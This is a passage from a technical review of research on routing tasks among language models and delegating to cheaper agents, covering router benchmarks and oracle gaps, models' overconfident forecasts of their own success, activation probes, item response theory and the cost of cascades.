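*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects about 390,000 graded answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. Producing them took around 1,000 hours of GPU time and $2,772 in fees. The models are split into two pools. The first has 20 small open models of around 7 billion parameters each, and routers choose among them for accuracy alone. The second has 13 flagship models from 2025 with very different prices, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The routers were trained on 70% of the questions and tested on the remaining 30%.

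| Average accuracy (%) | 20 small models, 15 datasets | 13 flagship models, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8 | 53.5 |
| Best single model | 68.0 (Qwen3-8B) | 66.0 (GPT-5) |
| Best router | 71.9 | 68.6 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1 | 69.2 |
| Oracle | 91.6 | 85.7 |

The best router in both pools was a version of Avengers, which groups similar training questions into 64 clusters and sends each new question to the model that did best in its cluster. It closed 17% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle among the small models, and 13% among the flagships. Three routers with more complex designs came within 1.7 points of it on the small models. One of them has about 14 billion trainable parameters, while Avengers trains no neural network.

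The savings were more impressive than the gains in accuracy. Avengers could match GPT-5's average accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. But some routers scored lower than GPT-5 alone. Li and colleagues had three routers choose only between GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B, which is close to a coordinator's choice between keeping a task and delegating it. One router, RouteLLM, beat GPT-5 by 1.7 points and cost 11% less. The other two scored 6 and 8 points below GPT-5. OpenRouter's commercial router scored about a quarter lower than GPT-5, even though it could also choose GPT-5. Companies still use routers, and OpenAI uses one in GPT-5.

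Lu and colleagues also found little difference between the best routing methods, in a wider test of 21 methods with six encoders on five benchmarks. The top five methods on each benchmark differed by only 0.22 points on average, and the best results were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Nearest-neighbour routing never ranked below third. The top methods also scored about the same when cost was included. On one benchmark, the top five cost-weighted scores were within 0.18 points of one another on average across four values of λ.

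### What the routers learn

Lu and colleagues hypothesize that routers learn which models are good overall, but not which one will solve a particular hard question. They define a question as hard if at most three models got it right or, in larger pools, if at most 30% of the models did. Hard questions made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark and accounted for 53% to 81% of the oracle gap. On these questions, the routers picked the models with the best overall records about as often as they did on other questions, although the correct answers came from a much wider mix of models.

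Li and colleagues saw this too. For 12% of the test questions, at most three of the 20 small models gave the right answer. On those questions, Avengers picked one of the correct models about 25% of the time. Picking at random would have succeeded at most 15% of the time, so the router had learned only a little about which model to choose.

Lu and colleagues found pairs of routers that chose different models on up to 70% of a benchmark's questions but had almost the same accuracy, because each was right where the other was wrong about equally often. They also took every pair of models in which one got a question right and the other got it wrong, and measured how often a router had given the higher estimate to the model that was right. This is AUROC applied to models within a question. Nearest-neighbour routing scored between 0.67 and 0.89 on the five benchmarks, and no learned router they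 compared beat it by more than 0.006. These figures make the routers look somewhat better than they are, because a fixed ranking of the models by overall accuracy would also score well above 0.5.

A shortage of training data could also explain why routers level off. To test this, Lu and colleagues raised the number of training questions from 23,027 to 302,371, roughly tripled the size of the encoder, and trained the encoder together with the router. Eight routers improved by 1.24 points on average, to 69.4%, which was still 13.3 points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router with the extra data and the larger encoder, but no further training, also reached 69.4%.

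This makes a shortage of data an unlikely explanation, at least for routers that read only the question. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers evidence from the models themselves, such as the start of an attempt. Routers could also use probes that read a model's internal activations.

### How much of the gap is luck?

The oracle picks a model after the answers are graded, so luck inflates its accuracy. Suppose two models each solve a question half of the time, independently of each other. In a table with one answer from each, at least one answer is right 75% of the time, so the oracle's accuracy is 75%. A router that has to pick one model in advance can't do better than 50%.

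Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates the two figures. If model *m* solves a question with probability *p*ₘ, a router that commits to one model can reach at most the highest *p*ₘ. If the models' answers are independent, an oracle with *n* models reaches

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

No such router can close the gap between the oracle and the best possible router. With ten models that each succeed 10% of the time, the oracle reaches 65% and the best possible router reaches 10%, a gap of 55 points.

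Chen measured the premium using 30 stored answers from each of eleven open models to every question. The premium was 0.4 points on GSM8K (school mathematics), 3.5 on the harder MATH-500, and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). The entire GSM8K premium came from 13 of the 500 questions.

These premiums, which come from luck, make up a larger share of the oracle gap as routers improve, because the gap shrinks. On MATH-500, where the oracle reached 91.3%, the premium would be 22% of the gap for a router with 75% accuracy and 57% for one with 85%.

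Lu and colleagues checked their own gap another way, by drawing ten answers from each model on one benchmark and counting a model as right if most of its answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, which left about 93% of the gap. This check probably overstates slightly how much of the gap repeats, because it compares the oracle's new accuracy with the router's old accuracy and treats a model that is right six times out of ten as always right. Still, these errors would have to be large to change the conclusion that most of the gap repeats.

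Other pools give quite different results. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, compared five versions of one vision-language model from separate training runs, counting the problems that each version solved at least one time in ten. Choosing the best version for each problem seemed to add 11.3 points, but sampling noise alone reproduced 9.6 of them. *VidRouteBench* (2026), a study of routers for video generation, picked the best option for each prompt on one run and scored it on another. On the second run, 47% of the apparent gain from choosing per prompt remained.

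These figures may be compatible. Five training runs of the same model probably have few real differences for an oracle to exploit, so most of the differences it selects on are noise. The nine different models in Lu and colleagues' check have more real differences. Video generation results were also very noisy from run to run.

Repeated sampling can miss lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, because a model that can't work out the answer may still choose the same letter every time. On GPQA, Li and colleagues' best small model got 59% right and the oracle got 97%. But if 20 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. Much of the 38-point gap may therefore come from lucky guesses, which a router cannot predict from the question. Rewording the question should expose some of them. *Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing* finds that a question that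 seems suitable for a small model in one run may no longer be suitable when it is reworded with the same meaning, or simply when the model is sampled again.

Bad grading distorts the tables as well. *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), an analysis of 67 models, at first reported that every model failed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 questions. An audit traced all 17 to evaluation errors, mostly reference answers that no response could match. With the errors corrected, the best model scored 98.8% and the oracle 100%. A perfect router could add only 1.2 points of accuracy on these questions, so the only good reason to use one there is to save money.

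### How much of the gap is task type?

If most of the gap came from differences between kinds of task, a coordinator could close it with a short list that names one model for each kind, such as arithmetic or extracting data from documents. Lee makes the best case for such a list. He ran 14 models twice on 98 questions of seven types, each in English, Korean and Hindi, for 294 questions in all. A question counted as correct only if the model got it right both times. Claude Opus 5 was the best single model with 245 correct, and the oracle had 274.

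Assigning one model to each task type recovered 21 of the 29 questions between them. Choosing a model separately for each language recovered two more. Seven of the eight questions that assigning by task type missed were coding questions, so this method was weakest on the kind of work that coding agents do.

By the same calculation, choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight recovers 22% of the oracle gap for the small models in Li and colleagues' results and 16% for the flagships, compared with 72% in Lee's data. Lee's stricter rule for counting an answer as right doesn't explain the difference, since the share in his data is still 61% if only the first run counts.

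The small size of his test is a more likely explanation. Lee acknowledges that he chose the models and scored them on the same 294 questions. There were only 42 questions of each type, and the chosen models beat Claude Opus 5 by an average of three questions per type. With 14 models to choose from, some would probably lead by that much through luck. Each task type also came from a single source, so a model that happened to suit that source's format would look like a specialist in that type of task. The share would probably fall on new questions, though nobody has measured by how much.

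Lee's second run is a reason for caution about small differences in general. He used the same models, questions and settings, with randomness set as low as possible, and 5.37% of the grades still changed. Across ten reasonable ways of scoring the results, five different models ranked first.

His findings on cost are more robust. Lee's final table, which assigns a model to each combination of task type and language, got 262 questions right for $3.33, while Claude Opus 5 got 245 right for $7.69. Most of the $3.33 went on Korean coding questions, which the table sent to Claude Fable 5. A version that sent all coding to the cheaper Grok 4.3 got 259 right for $0.51, about a fifteenth of the price of using Opus throughout. That accuracy was also measured on questions used to build the table, but the price difference is large enough that the saving would still be worthwhile if accuracy fell a fair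 amount on new questions.

### What a test of routers can establish

*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) separates the oracle gap from two smaller quantities. One is the gain that the best possible router could achieve using information available before any model answers, such as the wording of the prompt. The other is the gain that an actual router achieves. The oracle gap and an actual router's gain are easy to calculate from a table, but the best possible gain is usually unknown. Knowing it would show whether routers are failing to use the information in a question or the information isn't there. A poor result from one router doesn't settle this, because a better router might use more of the information.

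*VidRouteBench* found that features of the prompt partly predicted which video generator or setting would do best. The same test on twelve closed language models from RewardBench, which measures how well models judge other models' answers, found almost no predictable specialisation. The paper attributes the difference to the video pool's mix of cheap and expensive settings, because it is easier to predict which prompts a cheap setting can handle than which of several models will win. If that is right, it is good news for coordinators, who usually need to know whether a cheap agent will be good enough.

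In their own experiment, Shihab and colleagues tested eight small models on 200 to 300 questions from each of four benchmarks. The measured oracle gaps ranged from 9.7 to 30.7 points. They picked the best single model after seeing the results, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, so they calculated wider ones to account for this. All four gaps remained above zero, though the smallest could be as low as 1.6 points. The best router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the gap, similar to the shares in Li and colleagues' much larger test.

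Trying many routers and reporting the best has the same weakness, since the winner may have been lucky. Shihab and colleagues therefore calculated intervals for the best of eleven policies (three trained routers and eight that each always use one model). On every benchmark, the interval for the best policy's gain over the best single model started at zero, and the upper ends ranged from 12 to 21 points. With so few questions, the method can't distinguish a useless router from an excellent one. The result is a good reason to distrust small tests of routers, but it is little evidence about whether routing works.

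### From whole questions to parts of a task

Nearly all the rows in these tables are questions that a model answers in one go, without tools. Li and colleagues' flagship pool includes two datasets closer to an agent's work. On τ²-Bench, in which models use tools to help simulated customers, GPT-5 succeeded 70% of the time and the oracle 94%, but no router did better than GPT-5. On SWE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 and the best router each fixed 35% of the software bugs, while the oracle fixed 66%. GPT-5 fixed only 17%, so the router had learned which model suited the dataset, but apparently nothing useful about which model suited each bug.

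Every model in these tables gets the same prompt, but a coordinator can write a longer brief for a weaker sub-agent or give it a better search tool. The tables also contain no reviews of the models' answers, so they can help estimate a success rate but not how often a check would catch a failure. They go out of date quickly because a new model has to answer a large sample of the questions before a router can consider it.

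The biggest difference is that the tables grade models on whole tasks. On Gu and Lin's programming tasks, the column for the small MiniCPM5-2B would show only failures, so a router that aimed for accuracy would never pick it, even though it was a good sub-agent.

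## Predicting success before an attempt: stated confidence and internal signals

A coordinator has to decide how to assign a subtask that no model has tried, and tables of past results only cover old questions. The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask a model how likely it is to succeed. Researchers can also train a separate predictor or derive a forecast from a model's internal activity.

### Asking a model for its own odds

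*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model first stated its percentage chance of solving the task in one attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The model then attempted the task in a separate session. Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning, because a model that reasons at length could solve the task before giving its forecast.

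Every model overestimated its success rate. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts were better than chance at separating the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models weren't generally better forecasters. Stronger Claude models did forecast better than weaker ones, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

The newest models in those tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, but overconfidence has persisted in newer ones. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared two small models with GLM-5.2, a much stronger open model, on two sets of command-line tasks. Each model forecast its success from the task description alone, then made 32 attempts at every task. The average forecasts below are the actual success rates plus the measured overconfidence.

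| | TBLite: actual | TBLite: forecast | Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

The weaker models were more overconfident, so the forecasts hide most of the difference between them and GLM-5.2. On TBLite, the actual success rates span 31 percentage points, but the forecasts span only 9. On both sets, Qwen3.5-9B forecast higher odds of success than Tmax-9B but succeeded less often. A coordinator that invited bids from these two models, as in the contract net protocol, and chose the higher forecast would pick the one that succeeds less often.

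Suvarna and colleagues also report Brier scores on TBLite. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, Tmax-9B about 0.30 and Qwen3.5-9B about 0.40. Forecasting GLM-5.2's average success rate for every task would have scored 0.20 or less, and doing the same for each small model would have scored about 0.25 or less. All three models' forecasts were therefore less accurate than using their average success rates for every task.

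Forecasts look much better on competition mathematics. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to estimate its chance of solving each problem directly. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.86 on the 329 test problems for which it gave a usable estimate. They had the model answer directly if it stated at least 70%, and otherwise work through rounds of self-correction. With this rule, it solved 78.0% of the 423 test problems using 45,000 tokens per problem, compared with 56.3% and 18,200 tokens when it always answered directly.

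However, using self-correction on every problem solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens. The forecasts therefore saved about 5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by half a point, so a good AUROC doesn't guarantee a worthwhile saving. One reason the saving was small is that the 94 problems without a usable estimate all went to self-correction by default. Self-correction also used less than three times as many tokens as the alternative, a small gap compared with the price gap between a frontier model and a small one.

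Models also seem better at identifying extremes of difficulty than at ranking the tasks in between. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had language models rate the difficulty of graduate economics exam tasks from 1 to 10 before attempting them. The models identified the very hardest tasks, but below that level their ratings barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring to a task of average rated difficulty lowered the success rate by 12.6 percentage points, and the drop grew by 1.8 percentage points for each point lower a task was rated. A coordinator that checks only the subtasks it considers hard would miss these failures.

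### Decisions follow the stated odds

In Barkan and colleagues' second experiment, a model received nine contract offers in a row, each for one coding task. It earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined, with its earlier contracts and their results still in its context. Half the tasks were solvable, so accepting every contract would have earned nothing on average, the same as declining them all. A model with perfect forecasts would have earned an average of $0.50 per contract.

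Every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half the contracts by the fifth, which raised its profit. Its AUROC didn't improve, so it was no better at distinguishing tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. It had in effect raised its threshold, which would also have fixed the overconfident coordinator B in the first section. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience.

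To find out whether the models used their estimates sensibly, Barkan and colleagues looked for a cut-off in stated probability that separated accepted contracts from declined ones. A cut-off that could vary with the model's profit so far matched nearly all the decisions. The models were more cautious than an agent that cares only about average profit, which would accept at anything above 50%. An agent that requires 70%, for example, treats a $1 loss as 2.3 times as bad as a $1 gain is good.

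Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the estimates, so the errors came from the estimates. Their evidence is mostly the consistent cut-off. They also show that the decisions fit a utility function that rises with profit, but any cut-off between 0% and 100% implies such a function. Because the models wrote each forecast and decision on the same line, the two were likely to agree. Still, the result suggests that operators should correct a coordinator's probability estimates before changing its rules for using them.

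To make half of the contracts solvable for every model, Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that all the models had solved or all had failed. This leaves out tasks that a coordinator can do but its sub-agent can't, where deciding whether to delegate is hardest.

If an agent's decisions follow its expressed confidence, anything that changes that confidence can change what it delegates. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested this on question answering, where "delegating" meant calling a tool such as a search instead of answering unaided. They let a model reason about a question, added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to the end of its reasoning, and let it continue.

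Across nine open models and two sets of questions, the doubtful sentence raised tool use by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with the confident one. In two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a change as well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a question it had failed alone, or stopped using the tool on one it had solved alone. A median of 42% of changes were well targeted, only 2 points more than random selection would have achieved.

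Before any sentence was added, the models used the tool slightly more on questions they failed without it, by a median of 5.6 points. This suggests they had some sense of when they needed help, but the change in tool use after the sentence was added depended little on that sense. An instruction like "delegate when in doubt" could easily have the same weakness, changing how much a coordinator delegates more than which subtasks it picks. However, the experiment didn't involve sub-agents, and the added sentence was unrelated to the model's actual chances of success.

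### Forecasts during the work

An agent that has read the code and tried a fix should know more about its chances than one that has read only the bug report. Barkan and colleagues tested this in their third experiment, using 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Ten models could make up to 70 tool calls per task and gave a new forecast after each call.

Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below where it started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, which gradually erased the difference. Most of the OpenAI models became somewhat better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail as they progressed. Models with extended reasoning did no better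 than those without it.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model attempt each of 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro and other copies estimate its chances of success. Before the attempt, the estimating copies could search the code but not run or change it. During the attempt they read the record of the work so far, and afterwards they reviewed the finished change.

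| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Average forecast a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through | 67%, 63%, 47% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 58%, 37%, 17% |
| AUROC at the same points | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |
| Average forecast for the finished change | 73% | 77% | 61% |
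| AUROC for the finished change | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

For all three models, forecasts made before the attempt distinguished successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished work did, but the differences are well within the margin of error for 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. On one task in a web browser's code, the early forecast gave a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on a setting name that the agent might not know. The attempt failed, although the reviewer had given it an 82% chance after seeing a neat change.

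Confidence fell during the attempts here, whereas Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models grew more confident. The tasks here were harder, and a separate copy of the model made the forecasts, so the results don't necessarily conflict. In both cases, the change in confidence did little to predict the outcome. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast dropped from 58% to 17%, but the drop was 46 points on successes and only 38 on failures. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of long-running agents, found a similar problem. Halfway through, its agents were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded.

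Kaddour and colleagues reduced overconfidence by telling the reviewer to look for bugs. Claude's AUROC on finished changes rose from 0.55 to 0.64, at more than twice the cost per review, but for GPT the prompt only lowered all of its forecasts. A standard statistical correction fitted to known outcomes worked better for GPT, reducing the *expected calibration error* (roughly the average gap between stated and actual success rates) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. But with an AUROC of 0.58, a well-calibrated forecast has to stay close to 35% on most tasks, which makes it similar to coordinator A from the first section, which was perfectly calibrated but unable to choose.

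### Forecasting another model

A coordinator mostly needs to know how likely other agents are to succeed. In *Third-Party Language Model Performance Prediction from Instruction*, an early attempt to estimate this, Nadkarni, Wang and Smith (2024) trained language models to read a task's instructions and predict another model's score from 0 to 100. The typical error was around 20 points or more. Small predictors did no better than always guessing the average score. A predictor with 13 billion parameters reduced the error for GPT-4's exact-match scores from 36 points to 22, but running it took about as much compute as running many of the models whose scores it predicted.

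They had only about 120 tasks, so each predictor learned from fewer than 100 examples. Scarce data may explain some of the failure, although adding tasks from a second benchmark hardly helped. The predictors also estimated average scores on whole tasks, not success on particular questions.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) looked at tasks such as predicting one column of a medical or financial table from the others. A model's rating of its own skill, based on a description of the task, did not reliably predict how well it would do. The spread of its answers on unlabelled rows was more informative, partly because a model that doesn't understand a task may give nearly the same answer for every row. A coordinator could run a similar check on a sub-agent without knowing the right answers.

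Their results also show how narrow a capability profile may have to be. For GPT-4o mini, only 19% of the variation in performance was between datasets, and the rest was between columns of the same table. The share between datasets rose to 53% after Ren and colleagues adjusted for some columns being harder for any method to predict. So the model did have strengths in some subjects, but a good result on one task was weak evidence of how it would do on another task in the same subject.

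If models had private knowledge of their abilities, a sub-agent might forecast its own success better than the coordinator could, and the coordinator should ask it. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) compared models' predictions of their own correctness with their predictions of other models' correctness, across five model families, and found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. Some of the predictors saw the answer they were judging and others didn't, so the comparison applies at least partly to forecasts made before an attempt.

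*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which studied behaviour in general rather than success on tasks, similarly concluded that access to records of a model's past behaviour helps in predicting its later behaviour more than being that model does. Models that read their own records predicted their later behaviour with a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records, achieved 0.28.

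In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict how it would answer altered questions, and helped more than other models' explanations did. This suggests that a model has some access to how it reaches an answer that other models lack, but it doesn't show that the model can predict when its answer will be wrong.

There is little evidence on whether strong models misjudge weak ones. In the most direct test, a strong coordinator would forecast a named cheaper agent's success on each of a set of subtasks, and the agent would then attempt them. None of the experiments here does quite that, but Yang and colleagues come closest. They had several models read each mathematics problem and choose how much help gpt-oss-120b should get, from a single attempt to a group discussion. When gpt-oss-120b made the choice, it picked more help than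 necessary on 33% of problems. The Llama and Gemma models that solved the most problems picked more than necessary on 63% to 71%. They rarely gave too little help, but their choices were expensive. These models might have underestimated gpt-oss-120b, or they might have put little weight on cost.

A strong model could also make the opposite mistake and assume that tasks it finds easy are easy for everyone. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) calls this the curse of knowledge. It prompted models to answer exam questions as weaker students would, but capable models tended to answer correctly anyway. The students in question were human, so the result may not apply to small models.

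In one of Suvarna and colleagues' tasks, setting up a messaging service with token-based logins, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each estimated their own chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. If GLM-5.2 had used its own estimate to predict the smaller model's success, it would have confidently delegated the task. Qwen3.5-9B's estimate of itself would have supported the same decision.

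### Putting difficulty and ability on one scale

A coordinator can do without anyone's opinion if it has enough results. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of agents together. In its simplest form, an agent with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *b* with probability

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Ability (*θ*) and difficulty (*b*) use the same scale, and an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. If a subtask has *b* = 2, a sub-agent with *θ* = 1 has a 27% chance of solving it and a coordinator with *θ* = 4 has an 88% chance. To fit the model, a statistician takes a table of which agents solved which tasks and finds the values of *θ* and *b* that make those results most likely. The agents don't all need to have tried the same tasks, because the fit accounts for differences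 in task difficulty.

Because the formula gives each agent a single ability, it ranks tasks in the same order of difficulty for every agent. It can't represent a small model that is good at mathematics and poor at code unless it uses a separate scale for each.

It also has no value of *b* for a task that nobody has tried. For coding agents, *Agent psychometrics* (2026) instead predicts difficulty from features of the task. Some features come from a language model's numerical representation of the task. Others are a language model's grades of, for example, how much specialist knowledge the task needs and how easy it is to verify.

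Features used to predict success have to be available before the work starts. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) found that fixed features predict whether agents will repair a bug, but one of its three groups of features describes the correct repair. A coordinator could use only the other two, which describe the program and the request. The features also have to remain reliable when the instructions are reworded. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) describes an estimator that judges the scope of coding tasks partly from keywords. It got 85.1% of tasks right on the original instructions and 66.9% after a rewording that avoided the keywords. All of the new errors were underestimates, which would lead a coordinator to delegate too much.

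Difficulty ratings based on people's results may be a poor guide to which questions models get wrong, though schools and exam boards have plenty of them. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* compared the results of 21 models, treated as a class of students, with those of real students. In one set of questions, 70.4% of the third that people found hardest were solved by over 90% of the models. In another set, the figure was 32.2%. Someone who delegates by human difficulty may therefore hold back questions that a cheaper model could solve, and hand over some that it would get wrong.

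### Reading a forecast from a model's activations

When a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. These numbers may contain information about the model's chances that its stated odds don't. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that tries to extract it. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, built probes for mathematics and coding problems as follows:

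1. They ran a model several times on each training problem and recorded whether it succeeded.
2. They gave the model each problem again and saved its activations just before it would have written its first token.
3. They fitted one weight per activation, so that the weighted sum was high for problems the model solved and low for problems it failed. A logistic function turns the sum *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s), so a sum of 1.4 means 80%.
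4. They repeated this for every layer and for the last few token positions, and kept the version that worked best on a separate set of problems. They also used that set to bring the probabilities into line with actual success rates.
5. They tested the final probe once on new problems.

The probe only requires the model to read the prompt, which takes much less computation than an attempt. On mathematics, its AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.85, depending on the model and how it produced its answers. On coding problems, the highest AUROC was 0.91, for a small model that solved only 14% of them. A simple predictor based on word frequencies reached 0.86 for the same model, so much of the information the probe picked up was available from the text itself.

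Lugoloobi and colleagues also used about 4,000 competition problems whose difficulty for humans had been estimated from students' results with item response theory. From the same activations, one probe predicted how hard each problem was for students and another predicted the model's own success rate. The probes for human difficulty were more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. Even so, the success-rate probes predicted the model's failures better than the actual human difficulty ratings did.

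The probes predicted success less well when the model reasoned longer. The table shows OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning. The first two rows are averages over three sets of mathematics problems, and the last two are from the competition problems with human ratings.

| GPT-OSS-20B | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.6% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| AUROC of the probe for success | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
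| Rank correlation with the model's success rate | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Rank correlation with human difficulty | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues think longer reasoning makes the signal harder to read with a linear probe. In support of this, a small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.76 at the high setting, but it did much worse than the linear probe at predicting the success rate. Another possible cause is that they ran this model only five times per problem and it solves nearly everything, which leaves fewer failures to learn from and less variation to predict. Whatever the cause, the weaker signal is a problem for coordinators, because agents often reason at length and then take dozens of further steps that depend on what they find.

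Lugoloobi and colleagues tested the probes as a router among five options: two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at each reasoning level. The router subtracted a penalty for cost from each option's predicted chance of success, then picked the option with the highest result. On the MATH benchmark, it matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning while costing about 70% less. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 harder problems, it matched the best option's 93.3% accuracy for $1.15 instead of $1.75. It also beat a router based on item response theory on both benchmarks.

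Its choice on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, saved even more. A small mathematics model got 94.5% right for $0.34, while GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning got 94.4% for $2.40. Using the small model for every problem would save as much without a probe. The results on MATH and AIME are better evidence for probes, but they come from testing a range of cost penalties, and a user would have to choose one in advance.

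### The problem or the attempt?

A forecast can get a high AUROC by separating hard problems from easy ones, without any information about how a particular attempt is going. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and a 10% chance of solving each problem in the other half. A forecast based only on which half each problem belongs to has an AUROC of 0.90.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, uses this point to question claims that probes can foresee the outcome from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning. AUROC compares successes with failures, and the two can come from the same problem or from different ones. If *s* is the share of pairs from the same problem, then

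overall AUROC = s × AUROC within problems + (1 − s) × AUROC between problems

A forecaster that uses only the problem gives every attempt at it the same score, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. Most tests use one attempt per problem, which makes *s* zero, so they can't show whether a probe has learned anything about the attempt itself.

Bulut first measured how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether an answer is correct. For 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, he predicted each answer's correctness from the results of other attempts at the same problem, without using the question or the reasoning. The AUROC was 0.87, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported for published probes of reasoning. He then rebuilt one such probe using 128 mathematics problems with 256 answers each. After four tokens of reasoning, its overall AUROC was 0.85. When comparing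 answers to the same problem, its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance, across the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures.

A probe trained to detect differences between attempts did only slightly better on average. The signal was clear in three problems where failures were rare. In two of them, the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning first. Bulut tested small models on mathematics, so differences may be easier to detect with larger models and longer tasks.

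This criticism barely affects Lugoloobi and colleagues' routing results. Their probes read the activations before any reasoning starts, and Bulut says that routing on difficulty in this way is consistent with his findings. A coordinator choosing which subtasks to delegate needs to know how they differ in difficulty, and would need information about a particular attempt only when deciding whether to stop a sub-agent partway through. Barkan and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues collected their mid-task forecasts from one attempt per task, so even their better AUROCs may reflect only task difficulty. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) adds that scores pooled across an agent's steps also mix real foresight with how far along the agent is.

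If the useful signal is mostly about the problem, the activations don't have to come from the model that will do the work. This matters because companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal the models' activations. *LLM Router* (2026) runs each question through an open model and uses the activations to predict whether other models, including closed ones, will succeed. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) does something similar with one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and finds that simple classifiers can compete with more complex routers. A coordinator could likewise run its briefs through a small open model, but it would first need a few hundred past subtasks with known outcomes to train the probe.

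## Letting the cheap agent try first

A coordinator can use a cascade instead of forecasting whether a cheap agent will succeed. The cheap agent tries first, and the strong agent does the task only if a check rejects the result. A cascade helps only where checking is more reliable than forecasting.

### What a cascade costs

Let *c* be the cost of a cheap attempt, *v* the cost of a check and *C* the cost of a strong attempt. If the check accepts a share *a* of the cheap results, the average cost per task is

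c + v + (1 − a)C

Trying the cheap agent first costs less on average than going straight to the strong agent when *a* is greater than (*c* + *v*)/*C*, where *a* is the fraction of cheap results that the check accepts, and *c*, *v* and *C* are the costs of a cheap attempt, a check and a strong attempt. If a cheap attempt costs 1, a strong one costs 10 and the check is free, trying the cheap agent first saves money when the check accepts more than a tenth of its results. Unlike the break-even rule for delegation, this condition ignores the damage from wrong results that the check accepts.

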